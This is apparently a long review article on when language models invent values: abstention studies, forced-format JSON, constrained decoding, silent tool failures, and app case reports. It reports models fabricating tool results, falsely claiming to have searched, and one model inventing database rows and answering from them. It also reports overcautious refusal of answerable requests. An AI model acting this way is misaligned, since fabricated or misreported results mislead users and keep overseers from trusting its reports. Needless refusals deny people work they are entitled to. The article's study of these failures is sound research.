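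### How far to trust the rates

The individual percentages are less certain than their decimals imply. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B invented answers to 62.5% of the probes in the earlier paper and 40.0% in March, while Qwen3 4B 2507 went from 35% to 26%. The earlier test had only about 11 probes at this length, so a single probe could change a model's rate by 9 points. Eight runs don't solve this, because they repeat the same questions.

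Results sometimes differed between tests even with more probes. In a larger test at 128,000 tokens, with four sets of 150 probes, Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 38–41% of them. In March, at the same length, it invented answers to 57%, even at the temperature where it did best. GLM 4.5 was consistent, at 2% and 3%. So the contrast between the best and worst models is solid, but a 10-point difference between two models in the middle may be due to the choice of questions.

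The study has other limits. The documents are synthetic and in English, and Roig ran the tests in late 2025, so they include no newer models. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which focuses on business uses of AI. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different method. According to the paper, AI tools drafted most of its text and built its tables, which human researchers then reviewed. The tables have small discrepancies. For example, GLM 4.5's rate at 32,000 tokens is 1.88% in one table and 1.29% in another, apparently for the same setting.

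The closest thing to an outside check uses real hospital documents. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested 13 models on 614 questions about 104 reports. Physicians wrote the questions from the referral, before seeing the report, and 154 of the questions had no answer in the report. Because these gaps arose naturally, the questions are a fairer sample of what people ask than questions about a detail that a program left out, such as a pet deposit.

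The models answered between 12% and 26% of the unanswerable questions. Eleven of the 13 had similar overall scores, but their rates of false answers differed more than twofold. This supports Roig's view that finding facts and noticing their absence are separate abilities. Two models appear in both studies. Llama 4 Scout answered 26% of the unanswerable questions here and 44% of Roig's probes, while Llama 4 Maverick answered 23% and 29%. Scout had the higher rate in both studies, and both models had lower rates on single reports than on a hundred documents at once. The smallest model, Ministral 3 with 14 billion parameters, answered 18% of the unanswerable questions, fewer than either Llama. It also refused 20% of the questions that did have an answer, the highest share of any model. No model of 10 billion parameters or fewer was tested, so the study doesn't show how small models would do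 on real reports.

### Partial evidence and instructions to abstain

Roig's probes are questions about information that is entirely absent from the document. Real documents often give partial information instead. An email might promise payment "in March" without giving a day, and this seems to be harder for a model to handle than no date at all.

*CLADE* (2026) compared pages that contained nothing about the answer with pages that gave only its category. Compared with having no page, the first kind raised abstention by 28.5 points for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the second raised it by only 14.7. Of the answers the models gave, 84% to 95% were correct when the page included the answer, and 46% to 59% were correct when it gave only the category. In one case, all five models tested chose a specific bacterial pneumonia, some with full confidence.

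The main test offered a list of options, which probably encouraged this. In a smaller check with free text, no model named the exact answer from a category page, and between 17.5% and 45% of answers gave the category itself. Giving the category is like replying "in March" to a question about a vague email, which is a good answer.

Models also make mistakes with dates when a document contains several. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well models copy fields from images of bank checks, and the date was the hardest field for every commercial system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out 304 correct dates and 686 incorrect ones, because it listed every date-like string on the page. These errors are misreadings rather than inventions, since the wrong dates were on the page. Small Qwen models with extra training on the task learned to copy only the relevant date, and did as well as the commercial systems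 or better.

Telling the model that it may abstain is useful but doesn't prevent every error. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment by Setiawan on small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in which an explicit instruction worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading. In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a Llama 3.1 model told to write "No answer" was right 83% of the time about whether a question was answerable.

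Including an unanswerable question among the examples in a prompt can make models more cautious without making them better at judging when to refuse. When Sinha and McDonald added one, 12 of the 13 models became more likely to refuse questions that had an answer. Across all the models, the change removed a net 55 false answers, most of them from one model, but also 272 answers to answerable questions, three-quarters of which had been largely right.

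However, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested models on the same questions with sufficient and insufficient context, and found that they lean toward answering in both cases. It associates this with knowledge from training that leaks into the answer. Abstentions may also contain inventions. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that do not exist, examined 64 abstentions by hand and found that 36% made specific claims about related concepts. Roig's rule that the model should reply with only the value would keep such additions out of the answer.

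### Real findings and invented ones in the same format

A model can also move from real findings to invented ones while its output looks the same. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted a typo, a claim with its meaning reversed and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain") in each of 150 academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro, a large commercial model, to find the errors.

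The model found 3 of 6 planted errors when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in two small batches totalling ten papers, and 4 of 144 with 48 papers. In the last test, its output mentioned no difficulty and still included the requested table, with page numbers, the supposed original wording and a reason for each finding. But the findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that were in none of the papers.

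It is doubtful that batch size caused the collapse, as the researchers suggest. They sent the 48 papers in six batches of eight, but in an earlier batch of seven, the model found 15 of the 21 errors. One more paper seems unlikely to cause a near-total collapse. The model also had to open each paper from a link, and the researchers acknowledge that silent failures to fetch the text would explain the results equally well. In that case, the inventions are closer to answers given without tools than to misreadings of documents. The study tested only one model in one run, so it can't show which explanation is right.

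It does show that a tidy table with page references is not evidence that the model has read anything. As a simple check, the researchers recommend searching the source for each string the model lists as found, which would have caught the squirrel immediately.

### Newer small models at work in a house

More recent small models do very well at some jobs. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the separate tasks of a working home-automation system, using device lists from a real household and a real office. The table gives accuracy on three of the five tasks for seven of the models. The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters. Claude Sonnet 5 is a large commercial model included for comparison.

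| Model | Sorting requests by type | Controlling devices | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61% | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92% | 51% | 38% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 92% | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma4 12B | 86% | 96% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 99% | 100% |

A 4-billion-parameter model sorts requests into four types nearly as well as the commercial one, although with 36 test cases the comparison is rough. The same is not true of writing code, so a single size limit for "small models" would be wrong for at least one of these columns.

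Controlling devices is the task most like a grounded question. The model receives a request and a list of every device in the building, typically more than 20,000 tokens long, and has to return the right command. In 39 of the 116 cases, the requested device was not listed, and the right reply was an empty list. The model had explicit instructions to reply that way and never to substitute another device.

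Gemma4 E2B nevertheless issued a command in 87% of the impossible cases, and Qwen3.5 2B in 67%. Qwen3.5 4B instead refused too often, returning an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests. It was right on 20 of the 21 it acted on, a selective accuracy of 95% at 27% coverage of the possible requests. Its total score implies that it also refused all 39 impossible ones. So many refusals would be infuriating when switching on lamps, but the model might be the best of the three for scheduling payments, since a person could handle the refusals.

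The 0.8-billion-parameter model returned the same empty list all 116 times. Its 34% accuracy comes entirely from impossible requests, for which an empty list counted as a correct refusal. Among the larger models, the developers had compressed Gemma and Qwen in different ways, so the researchers could not separate the effects of compression from differences between the families.

Large models can make this kind of mistake too. In a live trial, someone asked for the lights to come on when the living-room door opened, but the house had no door sensor. The version of the system that ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 5 turned on every light in the house, while the versions that used local models for part of the work replied that there was no sensor.

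Kasnesis and colleagues also looked at how the models responded to impossible requests, when they should have done nothing. The models issued 70 commands, 53 of which named a device on the list. They had mostly picked a real device that nobody had asked for. A check that every device in the output exists would have passed those 53, just as a search of the mailbox for "12 March" would succeed if that were the due date of a different invoice.

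## Experiments that demand a value when none exists

In the home-automation test, a model could always return an empty list, but many forms don't allow an empty answer. An accounts program with a required due-date field rejects anything but a date, so a model that follows the form has to write one. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models the same question about the same input and changed only the format of the answer, to find out how much the form contributes to fabrication.

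### The same question in prose and in a form

Each input was a social-media post with its counts of likes and replies, but without the text of any reply. One post had 12,400 likes and 870 replies. The models had to describe how people had reacted, but the input didn't include that information, so they had to invent any description they gave.

Usman requested the answers in three formats: free text, JSON that let the model decline to answer by entering "insufficient_evidence" or a null (empty) value in any field, and JSON with required fields and no way to decline. The last format asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The table shows how often ten of the models invented an answer, usually out of 40 attempts. The last four are commercial and the others are open-weight.

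| Model | Free text | JSON with an exit | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
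| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

The bottom row is strong evidence that a form can cause fabrication. GPT-5.5 always invented a reaction when the form gave it no way to avoid naming one. It never did so when the form gave it a way, and almost never when it answered in prose.

Usman presents this as a general fact about language models, but required fields make much less difference for small models. The seven models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer already invented an answer in 91% of their free-text replies on average, so required fields could add at most 9 points. The question itself partly explains those free-text rates. Llama 3.1 8B invented answers to 40% of Roig's probes about missing facts, against 95% here. A model is more likely to guess the public mood from a post with thousands of likes than to guess the pet deposit from a lease with no pet clause.

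The exit also did little to help the open-weight models. Only Gemma4 26B invented clearly fewer answers with it.

Claude Haiku got its 0% by replying to all 40 required forms with a prose explanation of why it could not fill them in. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 attempts. A program that expects JSON would treat those replies as errors. For a payments system, an error is much better than an invented date, but somebody has to handle the error.

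Usman repeated the test with support tickets whose phone calls had never been transcribed. GPT-5.5 again invented values in 0% of prose answers and 100% of answers with required fields. It chose a customer sentiment from the fixed list in all 20 tickets but never made up a quote, because the quote field accepted any text and it could write "no quote available". A field that accepts only dates is like the fixed list in that the model can't use it to say the value is missing.

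The three Claude models invented nothing about the customers, although Sonnet had invented details about the crowds in 90% of attempts. A good result on one kind of form is therefore weak evidence of how a model will do on another. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals were due to the missing evidence.

In an earlier version of the task, a system instruction not to infer sentiment cut invention in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction had no effect on four of the six models tested. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, left every field null, which cut its invention rate from 100% to 0%. Each model made only ten attempts in this part of the experiment.

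### How software forces a valid form

In these tests the prompt only asked for JSON. Many systems enforce the format with constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break it. The developer first supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value that each may hold. The software then repeats four steps until the form is complete:

1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
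2. The software works out which tokens could come next in a valid document. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives the example of a document that so far consists of an opening brace. Only a quotation mark, which begins a field name, or a closing brace can follow.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1, and picks a token.

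*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the last two steps as

*P*′(*v*) = *P*(*v*)/*Z* if token *v* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the form requires a due date in the order year, month, day, and the supplier's email gives none. At the first character of the value, the model gives a probability of 0.97 to "N", the start of "N/A", 0.027 to "2", the start of a year, and 0.003 to the other digits together. The schema allows only digits here, so *Z* is 0.03 and the probability of "2" rises to 0.027/0.03, or 0.90. A few tokens later the form contains "2026-03-12", a valid date with no sign that the model had put 97% on leaving the date out.

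None of the four steps consults the email. The software checks that the value is a date, and any date will pass.

If the developer changes the schema to also accept "N/A", "N" keeps its probability of 0.97 and the model almost always reports that there is no date. But allowing "N/A" only helps if the model already favors it, because a model that strongly favors writing a date will still write one.

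Enforcing the format can still correct some values. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 79% and 100% of each model's outputs fitted the schema without enforcement, and all of them did with it. Two models had written receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", and enforcement turned these into the correct numbers. Errors of understanding remained, as in a task that needed a web search and an email. The smallest model requested only the search, with or without enforcement. Another model requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

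On harder material, the gap between valid and correct is wider. *STAGE* (2026) reports that enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 92% to 95%, while the accuracy of the values fell from 69% to 67%. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models and found that the output of one 8-billion-parameter model fitted the schema 99% of the time but had only 73% of the values right. Some of that gap comes from wording, because the benchmark's strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong if the expected answer is "American".

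Just asking for JSON can change which answer a model gives. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models to name one member of a broad category, such as a color. Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat and always did in JSON. Only six of the 44 models individually showed a measurable shift, all toward the most common answer. These questions have many right answers, so the result is only suggestive for invented dates. If it carries over, a model filling in a form would be more likely to repeat the same invented date each time it is asked.

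### An exit that small models can use

Usman also ran constrained decoding on five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When the schema had no option for a missing value, the models invented answers in 98% to 100% of attempts. This was almost inevitable, because the software had blocked every correct reply.

The version that let models decline to answer is more informative. They could give the sentiment as "insufficient_evidence" and leave the themes and the quote null. In about 200 attempts, no model declined to fill in any of these three fields. Two models declined a total of 12 times on a fourth field, how controversial the post was. A typical output gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction nobody had written, and then reported insufficient evidence of controversy.

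All five models had invented a reaction in at least 82% of their free-text replies, so they evidently gave invention a high probability from the start. Once a model has written "positive", matching themes and a matching quote are the most likely continuation. Usman concludes that the models decline to use the exit when that would mean giving up an answer, but the results don't require such a motive.

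Small models do not always ignore the exit. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used constrained decoding on three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had invented an answer every time in Usman's version with an exit. Setiawan's form had a separate field for choosing "answer" or "abstain", and the prompt told the model to abstain if the supplied passages were insufficient. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time.

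The two experiments differ in several ways, so the cause of the contrast is uncertain. Setiawan asked for facts such as a singer's name, which a model is less likely to infer than a mood. But the explicit rule and the separate decision are easy to copy. For example, an invoice form could put a field for whether the email states a due date before the field for the date itself.

The same models did much worse when Setiawan planted a wrong name in one passage. They answered 41.6% of those questions, and 63% of the answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan counts these repeated names as failures to abstain, but they are faithful to the supplied text, so for a grounded question the error is in the source.

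### When a tool reports success and returns nothing

A tool's result can also push a model to give a value that doesn't exist, if the result indicates that one was found. Sethi and colleagues built 1,024 test items around fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply. They forced the model to call the tool, which ruled out answers given without a call, and always returned an unusable result.

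The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. They excluded 336 items in which the question went beyond the tool's stated purpose, because "I cannot do that" could be a true answer. They counted a reply to any of the other 688 items as dishonest if it asserted a value or gave a false reason for withholding one.

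| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Success, with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |
| Success, with a corrupted value such as "#Zx!!" | 23.3% |
| Success, with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| Success, without the field that was needed | 14.0% |
| Success, with an empty result | 8.1% |
| Success, cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| Error, server failure | 0.0% |
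| Error, timeout | 0.0% |

Gemini reported the failure whenever the tool's output explicitly stated it, but often did not when it had to infer the failure from the contents. Fabrication rates are highest when something appears where the value should be, even if it is clearly not a value.

However, these rates don't measure how often the model invented a plausible balance, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model repeats the unusable contents, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" A customer would notice that at once, though a program that processes the response might not. Readers also can't rely on a warning, since only one of 5,111 responses gave a value and cautioned that it might be unreliable.

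The clean split between announced and unannounced failures doesn't hold everywhere. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026) gave four models multi-step tasks with real files and databases and made one of the tools fail. Over 2,100 runs, the models fabricated answers in 38% of cases where the tool returned only part of the data, and in 15% where the computer denied access to a file. In one run, a model summed the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of 32,000, when the true figure was 48,750. That answer is far more dangerous than "#Zx!!" because it looks like any other total and was calculated from real numbers.

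Llama 3.1 8B, the only small model of the four, had the highest fabrication rate, at 26% of all runs. Kaynar and colleagues then kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Returning an explicit denial instead of partial data cut the average fabrication rate from 35% to 16%, but the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 37% to 33%. Developers who use small models should therefore not count on the 0.0% that Gemini achieved.

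### Giving the failure a name

Sethi and colleagues checked the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building programs around a model. None included instructions for what the model should do if a tool failed. They then compared three changes to their own prompt, with which 14.1% of replies had been dishonest.

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Add an instruction to check the result | 6.5% |
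| Replace "use the tool's value" with an instruction to check it | 4.5% |
| Add a required status line, "OK" or "FAILED", before the answer | 0.9% |

Their explanation is that the first two changes tell the model to check the result but give it no alternative to answering. The status line gives it a state to report instead. The order probably matters too, because an honest report follows naturally from "FAILED", just as matching themes do from "positive".

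The status line also worked in three of the frameworks, though less completely. In CrewAI, which had the highest rate of dishonest replies, it reduced them from 28% to 6%. Other software can also read the line. Over 99% of the replies marked "FAILED" were honest, while nearly half of those that omitted the line were fabrications.

The status line is worth copying, but the test favors it. The added text also lists what counts as failure, including an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. This list nearly matches the benchmark's failure types, which may account for part of the improvement. Every result in the benchmark was also unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. A developer would need to know how often the line leads a model to reject good data.

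A general instruction to be honest helps less. When Kaynar and colleagues told the models to report unavailable data and never to fabricate, the overall fabrication rate fell from 17% to 14%. With partial data it rose from 38% to 40%, because a model that treats half the rows as the whole table has nothing to report as unavailable.

### When the request supplies every value

Shahriar and Mastoi (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Generation*, measured how often a well-formed tool call carries a wrong value when the right one is available. They tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 100 requests, for tasks such as checking the weather or writing an email. Each request named the tool and spelled out every value, so the model only had to copy them into JSON. They scored each stage separately, and the table gives the percentage of requests that passed each stage for the two Qwen models.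 Each of the other three models produced readable JSON for at most 9% of requests.

| Model and setting | Readable JSON | Right tool | All arguments present | All values right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, temperature 0 | 82% | 75% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, temperature 0.7 | 54% | 42% | 35% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, temperature 0.7 | 83% | 82% | 79% | 79% |

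Across all five models, 271 calls named the right tool and included every argument. Only three of these, about 1%, had a wrong value, and all three came from the smallest model at temperature 0.7. The paper's text and tables give different totals for failures, 658 and 732, but both include these three. Most failures were obvious because the program could not read the output at all. The "readable" column includes replies that could be read only after the researchers' software had stripped away surrounding text. Only 5 of 1,000 raw replies were pure JSON.

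Very small models can copy a value reliably once they get the format right. A tool call becomes risky when the request leaves out a value the tool needs, a case Shahriar and Mastoi did not test.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, compared complete and incomplete requests using 223 matched pairs from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use. The incomplete request in each pair lacked a value or a tool that it needed, as when a user asks to buy shares without naming the company. Gemma4 E4B attempted an action, such as placing an order, on 83% of the complete requests and 48% of the incomplete ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 83% and 22%. Not all of the actions on incomplete requests involved an invented value, because about half of the pairs removed a tool instead, and some incomplete requests included a step the model could properly take.

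The leaderboard doesn't score the turn with the missing information, so a model loses no points for guessing there. Kalai and colleagues describe this kind of incentive. When Liu and Han added one line telling GPT-5.4 not to ask questions, it acted on 23% of requests that lacked a value, up from 11%. Its official score on those items rose from 31.5% to 45%.

### How common such inputs are

All these experiments fix the situation in advance. Usman removed the evidence, Sethi and colleagues made the tool fail, and Shahriar and Mastoi supplied every value. A change in the replies can therefore be attributed to the format, the error message or the prompt, but none of the rates is a forecast for a working system. Sethi and colleagues' 14.1%, for example, is an average over eight equally common failures. The rate would be zero if every failure were a timeout and 45% if every failure were a redaction.

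To forecast how many values a model will invent, a company also needs to know how often its inputs lack the value, which none of these studies measures. Suppose a small model fills in a required due date for 1,000 emailed invoices and invents one whenever the email gives none. The number of invented dates will equal the number of emails without a date, whether that is 5 or 100. The company can estimate that number before choosing a model by reading a sample of its own email.

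A program can also fill in some fields itself instead of asking the model for them. Oliveira first had the phone model generate a whole puzzle, with the word, its category, a difficulty rating and five hints. Five days later, the app took the word from a prepared list and the model wrote only three short hints, which the app replaced with a fixed substitute if the model failed. If an accounts program already has the supplier's name and the invoice number in a database, the model doesn't have to supply them.

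## Case reports and trace studies: answers given without the tool

Sethi and colleagues forced their model to call a tool before it answered. Most software makes the call optional. In the session that introduced its search tool for apps, Apple describes a model that generates a search only when it determines that one is needed. A model can therefore have a working search tool and still answer without it.

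### Twenty good answers

The most detailed account of this comes from the developer of Fingertips, an app that stores text snippets for reuse. *I Gave an On-Device LLM a Search Tool*, which has circulated as a repost without the developer's name, describes a feature built on Apple's tool. A user would type a question such as "what do I send someone who hasn't paid?" An on-device model would search the stored snippets and name a suitable one, and the app would narrow the on-screen list to match.

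On 13 August 2026 the developer put the feature on an iPad and asked it roughly twenty questions. Every answer looked good, but the model had named snippets that were not in the library, such as "Payment Reminder" and "Late Invoice Chase". Most of the time it had not called the search tool and had instead written the sort of title that such a library would probably contain.

The developer found out only because the list on the screen kept coming up empty. The app filtered the list by comparing the titles in the answer with the titles the search had returned. The developer first suspected a bug in the comparison, but it was working correctly, and the titles in the answer did not exist.

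By then the developer had also written down two conclusions about the tool, but later withdrew both. The first was that it searched by meaning, because the answers suited the questions so well. In a direct test, however, a search for "paid" returned nothing, because no snippet contained that word. The second was that the tool could search only this app's data, because the model had written that it had no access to email.

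The account concludes that a fabricated answer reads exactly like a real one. The reader accepted twenty answers, which is some evidence for this, especially since the reader owned the library and was more likely than most people to notice a fabrication. But the developer was trying out a feature and did not compare invented answers with correct ones.

In *SpotlightSearchTool Not Invoked, Console Error*, a post on Apple's developer forum, another developer describes the same problem with the same tool in a different app. The developer reports that answers did not reflect the app's data and that a log suggested the model was not calling the tool.

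Case reports like these can show that a failure happens, how a particular person missed it and what exposed it, but not how often it happens. The developer of Fingertips did not count the wrong answers, and people are more likely to write about a tool that surprised them than about one that worked. Some developers do report success. In *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (2026), one tested Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop, and the small E4B version passed all 14 tool-calling checks.

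### Why requiring a search failed

The developer first tried a setting that requires the model to call a tool, but it made the app hang. The setting applied to every turn, including the one in which the model should have answered, so the model kept searching and never answered. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Tool_choice = auto sending content and tool_calls* describes the same endless loop in a different framework.

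Such a setting may not guarantee a search. Groq, which hosts models for other developers, explains in the support thread *Gpt-oss-120b ignoring tools* that it cannot make a model call a tool. For most models, its service returns an error if the model fails to make a required call.

A developer who controls each turn separately could avoid the loop by requiring a tool call in the first turn and forbidding one in the second. The model would then have the search results in its context when it answered, but it could still fail to use them.

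### Choosing from real titles

The rebuilt feature divides the work into three steps:

1. The model turns the question into three to six search words.
2. Ordinary search code looks up those words and returns snippets that exist.
3. The model receives a numbered list of their titles and quotes the ones that fit. The app then compares the answer with the list.

For the question about the unpaid bill, the model produced "invoice", "payment", "reminder" and "overdue". The search found five snippets, and the model named one of them. This was an easy test, because the prompt for the first step included almost the same question as an example, followed by the same four words.

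The model can still invent a title, although the developer claims that it no longer can. In the third step it writes a free sentence, which could name a snippet that is not on the list. Comparing the answer with the list afterwards gives only partial protection. The code looks for listed titles in the answer, so if the model names one real snippet and one invented one, the app shows the real one and leaves the invented one in the sentence. In a stricter design, the model would return only the numbers of its choices, and the app would print the titles.

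An accounts program could similarly extract every date from the supplier's email and let the model choose one as the due date, or choose "none". The model could still choose the date of issue by mistake, but it could not invent a date that isn't in the email.

A later review found that the rebuilt app itself could make a false statement. One of its privacy settings empties the search index, so with that setting on, every search came back empty and the app replied "Nothing in your library matches that" even though the library was full. The model was not at fault. Nothing in the index showed why it was empty, so the developer added a check of the setting before each search.

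### An invented share price

*Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment of 148 runs on five models. One part tested whether models claim to have looked something up when they have not. When asked for Apple's share price with no tool available, Qwen3 32B wrote in its reasoning that it had a stock price tool, then answered $193.67. A Llama 4 model answered the same question by saying it could not get real-time prices.

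The model that invented the price has 32 billion parameters, so it is not small. The only small model in the test, Llama 3.1 8B, never falsely claimed to have looked something up, and neither did the much larger Kimi K2. The rate of false claims was 7.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and 16.7% for both Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 32B. The post nevertheless concludes that the Llama models passed and Qwen3 failed.

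These percentages are very uncertain because each condition had only 6 to 14 trials. A rate of 16.7% could be one false claim in six. A model that made false claims 19% of the time would still make none in 14 trials about 5% of the time. The same uncertainty applies to Gemma's 14 successes on the laptop. The experimenter also detected false claims by searching for phrases such as "I searched", which could miss a model that stated an invented price without claiming to have searched. So the 0% for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show that it never invents prices.

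### Skipped calls and ignored results

Larger studies use traces, which record every tool call in a run, what the tool returned and the final answer. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, compared the traces of 19 models on 1,000 tasks from finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value chosen to differ from the one the model had probably learned in training. The other 250 needed no tool.

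The table covers six of the models, and the first three are small. The first four columns of figures show shares of the 750 tasks, and the last shows shares of the 250.

| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Used the tool correctly | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 30% | 2% | 47% | 98% |
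| Qwen3.5 9B | 26% | 3% | under 1% | 70% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 11% | 2% | 63% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19% | 2% | under 1% | 79% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 2% | under 1% | 86% | 1% |

Small models skipped the tool somewhat more often than large ones, at rates of 21% to 29%, compared with 12% to 25% for the other 16 models. Size doesn't fully explain the rates, since Qwen2.5 skipped 29% of calls at 7 billion parameters, 12% at 32 billion and 19% at 72 billion. A model that calls tools often may still use them badly. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool in nearly every task that didn't need one, but used the tool correctly in fewer than half of the tasks that needed one.

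Soni counts every reply without a tool call as a skipped call, which would include replies that admit to not knowing the value, so a skipped call is not always an invented answer. Two other small models, left out of Soni's main ranking, made no successful calls on the tasks that needed a tool, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. GLM-4 9B clearly made no calls, but the test software may have failed to recognize calls from Mistral 7B.

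Gurram used a rule to count runs in which a model reported a tool's result although no tool had run. Among the open-weight models, with 200 runs each, the rate was 42.5% for Hermes 3 (an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1), 6.5% for Qwen2.5 3B, 0% for Qwen2.5 7B and 17% for Qwen2.5 14B. The rate for the commercial Gemini 2.0 Flash was 38.5%. These are minimum figures, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged in the same runs.

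The software around the models also causes some answers given without the tool. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model got no tool result, the model requested a tool but the software ended the session without running it. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard function-calling interface. Developers may therefore be able to prevent many of these answers without changing the model.

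Gurram's study also tests readers more systematically than the Fingertips account does. Three people marked 100 answers from commercial models as right or wrong, with a description of each task but not the correct values. An automatic check compared 85 of these answers with the tools' true outputs, and its results differed from the readers' majority verdict on 18. In eight of those 18, the model had described a plausible result without running a tool, and the readers had accepted it.

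### What a call log proves

A complete log with no search in it shows conclusively that the model did not get the due date from the mailbox, without anyone having to judge how the answer reads. A log that contains a search is much weaker evidence of where the date came from.

The model may have called the tool and ignored its result. Soni found that Llama 3.1 8B did this in 38% of the tasks in which it called the tool, and Qwen2.5 7B in 7%. The tasks were designed to set the tool's value against a remembered one. Models ignored results most often in finance, and Soni suggests that they relied on remembered share prices and similar figures instead. A model has no remembered due date for a private invoice, so the rate may well be lower there. Large models with web search have a related weakness. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes tests by Fan and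 colleagues in which agents that had found relevant evidence used it less than a third of the time.

A model may also search for the wrong thing. Gurram replaced one value in a model's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as a different city or patient. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong answers rose from 26% to 71%. The models rarely detected the mismatch and searched again. The log of such a run contains a successful call and a real result, so the mistake is visible only in the search terms.

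A model may also look up the right data and then guess. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined 900 traces by hand, 30 from each of three models on each of ten tasks. None of the three models is small. Even Granite 4 Small has 32 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion and DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion. On the full benchmark from which the traces came, they scored 58.5%, 74.6% and 92.2% respectively. DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture as V3.1 but scored 59.4%, and Roig attributes the difference to V3.1's extra training.

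Granite 4 Small succeeded in only 3 of 90 runs that required calculations from spreadsheet files. The logs usually show it opening the right file with a tool, but it then estimated the totals from the text when it could have run a short program to add them up. In one run it gave a total of 305,460 when the correct figure was 920,968.

It did better with databases, where it tended to guess table and column names before checking them. On one such task it succeeded in 13 of 30 runs. When instructed to inspect the database's structure first, it succeeded in all 30.

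In some of the spreadsheet runs, Granite 4 Small tried to use its database tools on the files. When that failed, it created new tables, filled them with a few made-up rows and answered from those. A program that compared the answer with the tool's output could find that they matched exactly, because the model had invented the data the tool returned.

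## An audit of a deployed on-device model: do wrong answers look different?

In August 2026, Pandey and colleagues published a comparison of invented and correct answers, which the Fingertips account did not include. They audited thousands of answers from the general model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple ships on its devices, and tested whether anything visible in a confident answer shows that it is wrong.

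### The model and the questions

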